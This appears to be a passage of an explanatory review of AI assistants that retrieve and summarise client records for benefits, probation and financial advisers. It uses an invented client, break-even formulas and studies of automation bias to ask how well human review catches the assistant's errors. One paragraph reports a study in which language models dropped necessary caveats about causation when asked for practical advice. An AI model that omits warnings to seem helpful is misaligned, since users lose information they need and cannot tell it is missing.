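# AI assistants that bring up client history for advisers: effects on the quality of advice, and how well human review catches errors

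## What these assistants do, and what counts as better advice

A client-history assistant is software that retrieves a client's past records and condenses them for the client's adviser. An adviser here is anyone who gives a client guidance or decides on their case, including financial advisers, caseworkers, social workers and service-line agents. The records are mostly free text, such as meeting notes, messages and call logs. Many staff members add to them over the years, and a busy adviser may not have time to read them.

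The Ministry of Justice's *nDelius Contact Log Semantic Search* (2025) describes a tool that British probation staff use to search the log they keep on each offender. About 1,000 people a day used it in March 2025. Other tools are still being planned. Horton (2026), in *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge*, reports that a casework assistant for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the UK benefits ministry, won £50,000 of technical support to bring it closer to use. In *Building a modern employment service* (2026), DWP also plans to carry a claimant's context from one channel to the next, so that claimants don't have to start again each time.

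Whether the advice itself improves is a separate matter, and so is whether the adviser notices when the software gets something wrong.

### One client, from record to advice

Carol Pryce, an invented client, has claimed a benefit for six years. Her file holds 300 notes by eleven members of staff. In the second year she told a caseworker that hearing loss kept her from following phone calls, and the office agreed to write to her instead. In the fourth year she was caring for her mother, who died a year later. Last month the office phoned her about an appointment, she missed it, and her payment is about to be cut. She comes in to ask what she can do. If the rules excuse a missed appointment when the office ignored an agreed arrangement, the correct advice is to challenge the cut.

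A client's record can contain errors before any assistant uses it. If the caseworker typed "declines phone contact" in year two, the note recorded Mrs Pryce's inability as a refusal, and no later software can recover what she told them. In *Automated welfare embraces generative AI*, Anna Dent argues that benefits notes may contain the opinions of staff, and that claimants are talking to staff who can stop their money. AI now helps to write notes too. The Ministry of Justice reports that staff used its AI note-taker in 1.2 million probation meetings (*Justice Transcribe report*, 2026). Auditors have found errors in AI-written records elsewhere, and a mistake in such a note reaches the next assistant presented as fact.

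The probation tool then retrieves entries using both keyword search and semantic search, which compares the meaning of the query with that of each entry, scores each entry for relevance and returns those above a set threshold. An adviser who types "disability" into a tool like this might never see "can't follow calls, letters only" because that entry scored just below the threshold, and nothing on the screen would show that it was left out. Ministry staff can still search the whole log manually, but this helps only an adviser who suspects that something is missing.

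How often retrieval fails depends on the query. The ministry found that the tool's performance varied across five common search terms, including domestic abuse and accommodation, though no outside body had tested the tool. Practitioners labelled log entries for each term, and the ministry scored the tool chiefly by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of returned entries that are relevant, recall (R) is the share of relevant entries that the search returned, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If ten of Mrs Pryce's notes bear on her hearing and a search returns eight notes, six of them relevant, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67. F1 would be the same whether the four missed notes were trivial or included the agreement to write.

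Even when the search returns the right notes, the summary can leave out the agreement. It can also keep "cares for her mother" but drop the date, so that a caring role that ended with the mother's death appears current. The software then uses that summary to draft a suggestion that the client missed an appointment without good reason and should rebook. The suggestion is reasonable given the summary, but it is wrong. It could also be wrong with a perfect history if the software applied last year's rule.

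The adviser then reads the draft. She may notice Mrs Pryce's hearing aid and open the file, or she may be three appointments behind and read the draft aloud. Even if the conclusion is sound, the advice can fail if she explains the challenge in terms Mrs Pryce cannot follow or asks her to start it by phone.

### Three functions that products bundle together

This chain combines three jobs: recalling the client's record, looking up rules (which are the same for every client), and proposing an answer or a score for the case at hand. Below, "suggestion" means any output of these jobs that the adviser may accept, edit or ignore, whether it is a summary, a draft reply, an answer or a score.

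Vendors and ministries usually combine these jobs in one product. HelpFirst, a supplier profiled by the children's charity Coram (2025), condenses long case notes into client histories and searches those histories for particular risks. Salesforce, which sells customer-record software, describes a product for financial advisers that puts activity history, summaries for approval and prompts about at-risk clients in one workspace. Descriptions of the same tool can differ. Dent quotes a DWP employee who said that "a-cubed", a generative AI tool for jobcentre staff, would both summarise a claimant's old notes and answer questions from guidance. Big Issue, a British magazine, described a-cubed only as a way to search the guidance.

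Researchers find it easier to study each job separately, and most of the clear examples involve answering questions about rules. Caddy, which a British government AI unit built with a group of Citizens Advice offices, answers advisers' questions from trusted sources. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the process. An adviser asks about a client's problem, Caddy searches two approved websites and drafts an answer with links, and a supervisor approves or rejects the draft. If it is approved, the adviser explains it to the client in her own words. Caddy's weak answers came from vague questions and from gaps in the two websites. The chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers in Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* likewise explains benefit programmes. In finance, EMARKETER's *Wells Fargo gives advisors an AI copilot to speed client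 service* describes an assistant that answers questions about products and procedures.

Other studies test assistants that give advisers a score. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 27 bankers at a large German savings bank to judge ten personal loans each as investments, then showed them a model's risk rating for every loan and let them judge again. The bankers and the model worked from the same seven facts, such as the loan amount and the borrower's income, and the bankers had no client file to read. Their final recommendations were about three percentage points less accurate than the model's own, a difference that chance could explain. With so few bankers, the study cannot rule out that they were modestly less accurate than the model or modestly more accurate.

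Findings about one job cannot be assumed to apply to another, because the errors differ and so does the work of finding them. A supervisor can check an answer about rules by following a link to a page that is the same for everybody. A prediction that a loan will default can be checked later against whether it did. But checking a summary of Mrs Pryce's file means reading the file, which is the work the assistant is meant to save the adviser. Good results for Caddy and bad results for a risk score are therefore both weak evidence about how well an assistant recalls client history.

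### Measures of quality

Studies also differ in what they count as better advice. Six measures recur, and a tool can improve one while another stays the same or gets worse.

| Measure | Meaning | In Mrs Pryce's case |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The advice agrees with the rules and the facts | She learns that she can challenge the cut |
| Fit to circumstances | The advice suits this client's needs and limits | She can make the challenge in writing |
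| Completeness | The advice leaves out nothing that matters to the decision | She also learns the deadline |
| Client outcome | What happens to the client afterwards | Her payment is restored, or it is not |
| Repeat contact | Whether the client returns with the same problem | She does not need a second visit |
| Client satisfaction | How the client rates the service | Her score on the feedback form |

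Checking whether advice is correct is expensive because it takes someone who knows both the rules and the full record, so many evaluations use a proxy. *Caddy*, a government summary of the tool's randomised trial, reports as an initial result that 80% of answers were good enough to pass on without revision. The Stanford account describes the same figure as correct answers eight times out of ten, but it measures approval by a supervisor, who can approve a wrong answer. The summary adds that advisers with Caddy were 1.5 times more likely to resolve a client's issue, but according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*, this result comes from the advisers' own reports. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* judges letters by how much editing they needed. In pilots that produced over 500 letters, more than 45% needed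 no changes and a further 47% needed only minimal ones. Light editing could mean that the letters were good or that busy advisers skimmed them.

Outcomes and repeat contact are closer to what clients care about, but both are noisy measures of advice quality. Mrs Pryce may get her payment back because another official spots the mistake, not because the advice was good. If she doesn't return, the advice may have worked or she may have given up.

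Satisfaction is the measure most likely to mislead, and client-history assistants can easily raise it. Mrs Pryce's visit could go two ways. Without the assistant, the adviser asks her to go through six years of history again, takes forty minutes and wrongly tells her to accept the cut. She rates the service four out of ten. With the assistant, the adviser offers condolences about her mother, doesn't ask her to repeat anything, finishes in fifteen minutes and gives the same wrong advice. She rates it nine. She benefits from not having to repeat a painful story, but she loses the money in both cases.

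Something similar happens with human advisers who don't use AI. ASIC, the Australian financial regulator, reported in 2012 on 64 pieces of retirement advice that real consumers had sought for themselves. Assessors graded 39% poor, 58% adequate and only two cases good. Common faults included failing to fully investigate the client's circumstances and leaving out crucial topics such as debts, which are failures of fit and completeness. Yet, according to InvestSMART, an Australian investment site, 86% of the clients rated their advice as good quality and about 81% trusted it a lot. The sample is small, but the clients rated the advice far higher than the assessors did.

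Clients' willingness to act on advice is also an unreliable measure of its quality. In the second stage of the German study, bank customers followed advice that a banker had shaped more closely than the model's own advice, although each was right on seven of the ten loans the customers saw. A follow-up online experiment found that the difference came mainly from emotional trust in a human source, with no sign that people expected better advice from one.

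### Terms for the human check

A system has a human in the loop when a person must see its output, and can change it, before it takes effect. The law has its own tests for when such a review counts. The reviewer need not be the adviser. In Caddy, according to the user guide *Introducing Caddy*, a supervisor checks each answer first, and the adviser sees only approved answers or the supervisor's comments on a rejected one. Councils helping to design a note-taking tool want the check even earlier, and MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) commits the team to officer review before any AI-written text enters a case record.

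Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without checking it adequately, even when other information contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong suggestion, for example if the adviser tells Mrs Pryce to accept the cut because the draft recommended it. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not mention it. The adviser would make this error if the summary left out the agreement to write and she therefore never asked about it.

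Underreliance is the opposite error, in which people reject or ignore correct suggestions. For example, the summary may show the agreement, but an adviser who distrusts the software skips past it. An override is any decision that departs from the suggestion, whether the decision is right or wrong. A high override rate may therefore mean that staff are alert, that the tool is poor or that staff are stubborn. Only comparing their decisions with the right answers can show which.

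### What each kind of study can show

A randomised trial gives the tool to advisers chosen at random, so differences between the groups that are larger than chance would produce come from the tool. A staggered rollout compares teams that already have the tool with teams still waiting for it. This shows the tool's effect if both sets of teams would have changed by the same amount without it. An audit checks finished work against a standard and shows how common faults are, but not by itself what caused them.

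In ASIC's 2025 review of 100 files of advice to set up a self-managed pension fund, 62 files failed to demonstrate that the adviser had met the duty to act in the client's best interests. Of the 47 files with a record of vetting before the advice went out, 33 failed (70%). By subtraction, so did 29 of the other 53 (55%). Vetting let many failing files through, but this comparison doesn't establish what effect it had. It may still have helped, if firms sent their most doubtful cases to be vetted.

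Staff surveys are common and relatively cheap. DWP (2026) drew partly on 1,716 user responses to evaluate Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general office assistant. Such responses are useful for learning how employees experience a tool, but they don't show whether claimants got the right advice.

When advisers are free to ignore a tool, the effect of access can differ from the effect of use. The effect of access is the average change from being given the tool, while the effect of use is the average change among those who used it because they were given it. Suppose that advisers with access give correct advice in 74% of cases and advisers without it in 70%. The effect of access is four percentage points. If only 40% of those with access used the tool, and nobody in the other group did, the effect of use is 4 ÷ 0.4, or ten percentage points. This calculation is valid only if access changes the advice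 solely through use. A manager deciding whether to buy the tool should look at the effect of access, because some advisers may not use it. Comparing users with non-users measures neither effect, because advisers keen to use the tool may have given better advice to begin with.

### The missing trial

We have found no randomised trial of advisers that isolates the effect of recalling client history. Our latest search was brief and focused on financial advice, and it did not cover medical databases or other sectors, so such a trial may exist. Finance researchers have studied AI that advises the public directly, as in *AI Financial Advice* (2026). Ylva Baeckström, who co-authored the research reported in King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk*, calls using AI to complement human advice an important area for future work.

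The most closely related trial is still in progress, and its registration contains no results. *Leveraging Technology to Enhance Access to Financial Advice* (d'Astous and Voigt, 2026) randomly assigns Canadian financial planners to recommend portfolios with or without generative AI. The clients are hypothetical, with an age, a gender and a risk tolerance but no history for an assistant to bring up. The researchers could not recruit the roughly 1,000 planners they had aimed for, so an amendment dated November 2026 adds self-described financial advisers from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, to reach roughly 100 people in each group.

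A trial could fill this gap by giving every adviser the same rules look-up and the same real or realistic client files, with a randomly chosen half also getting a tool that retrieves and summarises material from those files. Judges who had read each file in full would then assess the advice. The main expense would be the time judges spent reading.

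## Why a human check may or may not catch an error

Until someone runs such a trial, we can still calculate how good a human check has to be. An adviser who uses an AI assistant can fail a client by accepting a wrong suggestion or overruling a right one. The accuracy of her advice depends on how often she does each and how often the assistant is wrong.

### The break-even point

Let p be the probability that the assistant's suggestion is right. Let c be the probability that the adviser's final advice is right when the suggestion is right, and w the probability that her advice is right when the suggestion is wrong. Her final accuracy is then

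pc + (1 − p)w

If h is her accuracy without the assistant, the assistant helps only when this sum is greater than h. As long as c is greater than w, that means

p > (h − w)/(c − w)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an adviser working alone gives correct advice to 70 clients in every 100. With the assistant, she is right in 90% of cases when its suggestion is right and in 40% when it is wrong. She does as well with the assistant as she would alone if its suggestions are right in (0.70 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 60%, of cases. If the assistant is right for 80 clients in 100, she advises 72 of those 80 and 8 of the other 20 correctly, for a total of 80. If it is right for only 50, she advises 45 + 20 = 65 correctly, five fewer than she would alone.

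If an assistant's suggestions are right for 80 clients, and an adviser corrects eight wrong suggestions but replaces eight right ones with wrong advice, the final advice is still right for 80 clients. Her review makes the advice more accurate than the assistant's suggestions only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

The break-even formula assumes that the unaided adviser is equally accurate on the cases the assistant gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Often she won't be, because a confusing file is hard for both of them. Let r be her unaided accuracy where the assistant is right, and s her unaided accuracy where it is wrong. The condition becomes

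p > (s − w)/[(c − r) + (s − w)]

With r at 0.75 and s at 0.50, the break-even point in the example falls from 0.60 to 0.40. A wrong suggestion does less damage on cases she would probably have got wrong anyway than on cases she would have found easy.

Wrong suggestions reduce people's accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), some forms of assistance helped fact-checkers most when right but also harmed them most when wrong, so overall accuracy did not rise. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with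 suggested ratings. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to win the readers' trust.

### Attention and workload

Experienced radiologists know how to read a mammogram, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, trace automation bias largely to attention. When people have several tasks at once, the manual ones compete for their attention with the automated one, and they monitor the machine less. They found the bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. An adviser who is listening to Mrs Pryce while another client waits may pay less attention to the draft on her screen because it already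 looks finished.

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviews the research with a focus on software that advises clinicians. Most studies found that the software improved performance overall, but researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. The version of the review in Goddard's doctoral thesis covers 74 studies and pools four medical ones. In those four, clinicians who saw wrong computer advice made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 cases, compared with 172 of 407 for clinicians who did not see it. The pooled estimate is a 26% increase in risk (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Many of the clinicians would evidently have made the error without the software, so attributing every error that matches wrong advice to the software would exaggerate the harm. Four other studies in the thesis recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted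 a system, and found that clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases.

Goddard links heavier workloads, harder tasks and time pressure to greater reliance on software, though in one study people inspected the data more closely when trials were harder. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that recorded participants' checking. In it, 120 senior medical students prescribed for fictional patients on a simulated system, sometimes with correct safety alerts, sometimes with wrong ones and sometimes with none. The students could open a drug reference with one click, and the researchers had told them that alerts could be wrong and that the reference took priority.

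In the scenarios where students opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it when they had no alerts, but only 18% when they had correct ones. With wrong alerts, fewer students opened the page for the dangerous medicine than when they had no alerts. Among students with wrong alerts, 46% opened the reference that would have revealed the prescribing error but still missed it, as did 35% of those without alerts. An audit log that records which pages an adviser opened would therefore be weak evidence that she had checked them.

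In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, students who missed errors reported a lower mental load than those who caught them, which complicates the workload explanation. They may have missed the errors because they had stopped searching rather than because the task overwhelmed them. If so, a lighter caseload would give advisers time to check but would not by itself make them check.

### The cost of checking a summary

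The students had at most eight medicines to check, each with its own reference page. A client's file has no such list. An adviser who doubts a line in the summary, such as the one about Mrs Pryce's mother, can open the original note and see its date. But if the summary leaves out the agreement to write to her, the adviser has no line to check, and only reading the file is sure to reveal the omission.

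An answer about rules can leave out an exception too, but the page it links to is much shorter than six years of notes.

The wording of a request can also affect what a language model leaves out. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models business statistics that were too weak to show causation. The models kept the necessary caution in at least 91.7% of trials when the request was academic, but in no more than 18.3% when it was for practical advice. Someone who read only the practical advice would have had no sign that a warning was missing. The experiment did not involve client files, but a caseworker's request for a summary is also practical.

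Nobody seems to have published timings of advisers checking summaries against whole files, so these figures are invented. Suppose each of Mrs Pryce's 300 notes takes 30 seconds to read. The adviser would spend 20 minutes skimming the file without an assistant, but reads the assistant's summary in two minutes, saving 18. The table assumes that only one note records the agreement to write and that the summary does not cite it.

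| Check | Extra time | Time still saved | Chance of reaching the missing note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only the summary | None | 18 minutes | None |
| Open the eight notes it cites | 4 minutes | 14 minutes | None |
| Read 30 notes chosen at random | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 10% |
| Read all 300 notes | 150 minutes | None (132 minutes lost) | 100% |

An adviser can quickly open the cited notes and spot a misquotation or an old date, but she won't find the missing agreement there. Reading all the notes would take her to it, but would take more time than the assistant saves on eight clients. Reading notes at random is more likely to turn up the agreement if several notes mention it. The chance of reading at least one such note rises from 10% when there is only one to about 27% when there are three, though the adviser must still notice what she has read.

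Even so, using the summary is no worse than working without it. In her 20 minutes, the adviser would have skimmed only 40 of the 300 notes. If she picked them at random, she would have had a 13% chance of reaching the agreement. An assistant that includes such agreements in most of its summaries would do much better than that, even if nobody caught the ones it missed.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

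As an assistant improves, each check is less likely to find an error. Suppose that opening the cited notes takes four minutes and exposes half of all errors, and that every error caught saves the office two hours of later work. If one summary in five contains an error, the average check saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 120 = 12 minutes, three times as long as it takes. If one in fifty does, the average check saves only 1.2 minutes. On these figures, checking saves more time than it takes only when more than one summary in 15 contains an error.

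Counting the client's loss changes the result. If a wrong decision does Mrs Pryce harm that the office values at another 18 hours of work, a check is worth 12 minutes even when only one summary in fifty is wrong. But because Mrs Pryce bears most of the loss and the adviser spends the four minutes on the check, an adviser whose manager counts appointments has a reason to skip it even when it is well worth making.

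Experience has the same effect, since an adviser who has checked forty summaries and found no errors will expect none in the next. Goddard's review includes several studies in which people monitored a system less well when it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and some in which they did better with a less reliable one.

In the accuracy formula, this means that w may fall as p rises. Take the adviser who gives correct advice to 80 clients in 100. If an upgrade raises the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 85%, but she relaxes and w drops from 0.40 to 0.10, her final accuracy falls from 80% to 78% (0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10). An adviser who defers more will usually also overrule fewer right suggestions, and a rise in c from 0.90 to a little over 0.92 would cancel the loss. Whether an upgrade helps therefore depends on how it changes the adviser's habits, which a manager can't learn by testing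 the software alone.

### Two reviewers who read the same summary

A second reviewer may catch errors that the first misses. If each reviewer catches 40% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 36% (0.6 × 0.6) and catch 64%.

Reviewers who read the same summary tend to miss the same errors. In a hypothetical set of 100 faulty summaries, 50 contain a visible error, such as two conflicting dates, and 50 leave something out. A reviewer who reads only the summaries catches 40 of the visible errors (80%) and none of the omissions. A second reviewer who works the same way catches eight of the ten remaining visible errors, bringing the total to 48. Adding more reviewers who read only the summaries could not raise the total above 50.

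Suppose instead that the second reviewer works from the file and catches 40% of errors of either kind. She finds 24 of the 60 errors the first reviewer missed, so together they catch 64. Her own catch rate is the same as before, but the pair catches more because she can see errors that her colleague could not.

In general, if each reviewer misses a share m of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

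m² + ρm(1 − m)

For the two people reading the same summary, m is 0.6 and ρ is about 0.67, which gives 52%. For independent reviewers, ρ is zero. A correlation can also arise if a second reviewer checks less carefully after seeing a colleague's approval, and Parasuraman and Manzey report that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Caddy's supervisors have some protection against missing the same errors because they can open the linked source, but a supervisor who approves a client summary without opening the file has none unless she knows the client.

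### What the adviser knows and the record lacks

The adviser meeting Mrs Pryce can see her hearing aid and ask why she missed the appointment. The assistant can retrieve a note from year two that the adviser would never have found. Because they use different evidence, they may make mistakes in different cases, so they could do better together than either does alone.

Suppose an adviser alone would be wrong about 30 clients in 100 and the assistant about 20. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about only six clients, so an adviser who could always tell which answer was right would reach 94% accuracy. If the assistant errs only where she would have erred too, both are wrong about 20 clients, and she could not exceed the assistant's 80% accuracy even if she always chose the better answer.

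*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) develops this idea in a mathematical model. A person who weighs each piece of evidence correctly does at least as well with AI as either would alone, and does better unless the AI's evidence already contains everything she knows. People who misjudge the weights have no such guarantee, and a more capable AI can make their joint decisions less accurate. They can still gain a lot from AI, however. In the data to which the researchers applied the model, assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points even though workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have.

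*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives a favourable example from law. People checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can enter against someone who has not responded to a claim. Reviewers with an assistant generally did better than both unaided reviewers and the assistant alone. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. They also had a set list of requirements to check. An adviser reading a summary of a client's life has no such list, so her advantage over the assistant depends on what she notices in the room and what she thinks to ask.

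## Experiments with practising caseworkers and other professionals

Whether an assistant helps depends on how often advisers answer correctly after seeing a correct suggestion and after seeing an incorrect one. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues measured both in a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles (*LLMs in social services*, 2026). The caseworkers help people apply for a dozen or more public programmes but don't decide the claims. They had about four years' experience on average.

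Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of the federal Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps). A card above each question gave five facts about a fictional client, such as age and disability status. The researchers took the topics from mistakes auditors had found in real cases, drafted the questions with GPT-4, and had two quality-control experts confirm each answer. They wanted difficult questions, and the caseworkers said only about half resembled their daily work.

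A control group of 31 saw only the card and the question. The other 94 also saw a suggestion that appeared gradually on the screen, like a chatbot's reply. The researchers had picked the suggestions beforehand from answers given by language models, choosing the most helpful right answer and the most plausible wrong one. They gave each of these caseworkers between 0 and 21 wrong suggestions out of 45, so the assistant's accuracy ranged from 100% to 53%. The results should therefore stay relevant for longer than those from a test of one product, although newer models may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

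Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right, where guessing would have scored 20–25%. Suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, but more than half of those who saw suggestions had an assistant that was at least 96% accurate. The gain was 8 points with assistants that were 53–73% accurate, 24 points with those that were 80–93% accurate, and 27 points with those that were 96–100% accurate.

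The middle group is the best guide to a real product. Nava, a company that built a chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers, provided the model for the experiment. Its chatbot answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but 76% when the researchers asked them in open form, as a caseworker would. Suggestions didn't save time in the experiment. The typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

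Caseworkers with the best assistants scored only about 76%, though they would have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion. Their scores levelled off once the assistant's accuracy reached around 80%, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". The shortfall was largest on the harder questions. Even when every suggestion was right, caseworkers answered only 65% of these correctly, against 22% for the control group. On these figures, improving a chatbot's accuracy from 90% to 98% may do very little for clients.

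### Where wrong suggestions did most harm

To compare the effects of right and wrong suggestions, the researchers used the 35 questions for which they had a plausible wrong answer. They sorted these into easy, medium and hard by how well the control group had done on them. The last column below, calculated from the other three with the break-even formula, shows how accurate an assistant must be on questions of each difficulty before it helps.

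| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

On easy questions, a correct suggestion raised caseworkers' scores by about 10 points, and an incorrect one lowered them by 45, because caseworkers who would probably have answered correctly on their own switched to the wrong answer. On hard questions, their scores without help were already low, so incorrect suggestions could not lower them much, and even an assistant that was wrong most of the time could have helped.

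The figures for easy questions come from only four questions, so 81% is a rough estimate. It is probably also too high, since some questions will have counted as easy because the few control caseworkers who answered them were lucky. This exaggerates how well caseworkers do unaided and how much a wrong suggestion lowers their accuracy. By the same reasoning, 17% is probably too low for hard questions.

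The 36% figure is low because these 35 questions were harder than the test as a whole. The researchers fitted a line to scores on all 45 questions, and it reaches the control group's 49% when the assistant is about 48% accurate, just below the accuracy of the worst assistant they tried. On a mixed set of questions like these, an assistant therefore has to be right about half the time to improve scores.

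Advisers who can choose when to consult the assistant will do better than these averages, because they can answer the easy questions themselves and ask about the ones they find hard. Caddy, the Citizens Advice tool, works this way. A client-history summary usually doesn't, because it appears for every client, including those the adviser remembers well. An adviser whose correct memory of a client is contradicted by the summary is like a caseworker who sees a wrong suggestion on an easy question.

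### Why caseworkers could not sort good suggestions from bad

After the test, caseworkers estimated on average that 76% of the suggestions had been right, but their estimates were almost uncorrelated with actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They followed suggestions from good and bad assistants at about the same rate. Caseworkers who had agreed with more suggestions so far were more likely to agree with the next one, and this predicted agreement better than the quality of the assistant did. Years of experience made little difference to caseworkers' scores.

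Caseworkers who thought highly of the assistant scored better than those who did not, even though their opinion of it was almost unrelated to its quality. Every assistant in the experiment was at least roughly as accurate as an unaided caseworker, so following it more often tended to raise scores. The same trust in a tool less accurate than an unaided caseworker would have lowered them.

The caseworkers had little means of checking the suggestions, however, because the researchers had asked them not to use Google or other tools and the suggestions cited no sources. The experiment therefore measures how well caseworkers catch errors using only what they already know. Nava's actual chatbot quotes the policy documents it relies on, and Caddy links to the pages it uses. Caseworkers might catch many more errors if they had the relevant rule in front of them and took the time to read it.

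Gosciak and colleagues attribute caseworkers' failure to use correct suggestions mainly to a lack of trust, but simpler explanations may account for part of the gap. The suggestions did not give the letter of an answer, so caseworkers had to work out which option each one supported and could pick the wrong one. Some caseworkers were also not reading closely. Midway through the test, 37% failed a check that told them to select a particular answer. The check was demanding, though, and those who failed it did not score significantly lower than the rest. Excluding them hardly changes the main results.

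Advisers may also ignore good suggestions because managers can see what they do. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations when a human-resources evaluator could see how much they relied on them. The researchers matched this drop by overruling 14% of the recommendations accepted by workers whose reliance was hidden. If an employer tracks how often staff accept an assistant's suggestions in order to catch overreliance, it could also discourage them from accepting correct ones.

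### Questions that turned on the client's circumstances

For four of each caseworker's 45 questions, the right answer depended on the client's circumstances. One was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A client over 60 who received a qualifying benefit could, but a younger client with no legal disability could not. Caseworkers found these questions harder than the others, whether or not they saw suggestions, and the difference was largest when the suggestion was wrong.

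This part of the experiment is the closest to Mrs Pryce's case, where the advice depends on combining a rule about missed appointments with a fact about her hearing. But the caseworkers had all the facts they needed on a five-line card, and those who went wrong had overlooked or misapplied something in front of them. No assistant had searched a file for them, so none could have left out a fact. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about answers to rules questions but only weak evidence about client histories.

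### Recruiters who could look further

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job. One group worked without AI. The others received recommendations from a perfect, a good or a weaker algorithm, and each recruiter knew how good their algorithm was. They could check a recommendation by opening more information about the candidate, whereas the caseworkers in Los Angeles could do little except think harder. Dell'Acqua recorded what information the recruiters opened and how long they spent on each candidate.

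The recruiters judged the candidates' mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had tested the same people in mathematics, so he could compare each judgement with a real score. Recruiters with the better algorithms were less accurate than those with the weaker one. They spent less time on the applications, made less effort and were more likely to just pick the recommended candidate. Recruiters with the weaker algorithm also improved as they learned to work with it.

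Dell'Acqua had predicted this with a mathematical model. A recruiter sees a score s between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and a parameter a measures how well the scores separate good candidates from bad. At a = 1 they carry no information, and as a increases they approach certainty. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score s is good is

s^(a − 1) / [s^(a − 1) + (1 − s)^(a − 1)]

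The recruiter can act on this chance alone, or she can make an effort that always reveals the truth. A correct decision is worth 1, and making the effort subtracts C. The effort is worthwhile only when the chance is between C and 1 − C, because outside that range she is already confident enough to decide without it. The following model results use C = 0.2.

| Accuracy of the scores alone | Share of candidates she investigates | Her final accuracy |
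|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 97% | 6% | 98.8% |

When the scores improve from 65% to 75%, the recruiter investigates fewer candidates and makes more mistakes. Only much better scores make up for the lost effort. The decline is so clear partly because the model assumes that effort never fails. Her choice is reasonable by her own reckoning, because she values the effort she saves more than avoiding the extra mistakes. Those mistakes harm the employer and the candidates she wrongly rejects.

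People often retell the result in a stronger form. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a book in which Ethan Mollick, a professor of management, claims that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with no AI. In his own summary, Dell'Acqua compares only recruiters who had better algorithms with those who had worse ones. His result is a reason to watch what staff do after an upgrade, but it doesn't show that they would be better off without the tool.

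Better tools lowered accuracy among the recruiters but raised it among the caseworkers. The caseworkers didn't know how good their assistant was and couldn't work it out, so they had no reason to be less careful when it was excellent. They also had no further information to open, so being less careful would have done less harm. An adviser with a client-history assistant is more like a recruiter, because she will form a view of the tool over months of use and has a file she can choose whether to open.

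The results were due mainly to the more experienced recruiters, because they were more willing to depart from the algorithm's advice. Their departures improved on the weaker algorithm's advice, but with the perfect algorithm every departure was a mistake, and they did worse than less experienced colleagues.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI improved performance overall, and more experienced experts relied on it less. In about 7% of cases, however, an expert abandoned a correct first estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI, which is within the range Goddard found in earlier medical studies. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Counting advisers'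 mistakes about amounts or dates could therefore miss some of the harm caused by rushed appointments.

### Professionals who oversaw a biased recommendation

Advisers may also be expected to catch an assistant that treats some clients unfairly. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

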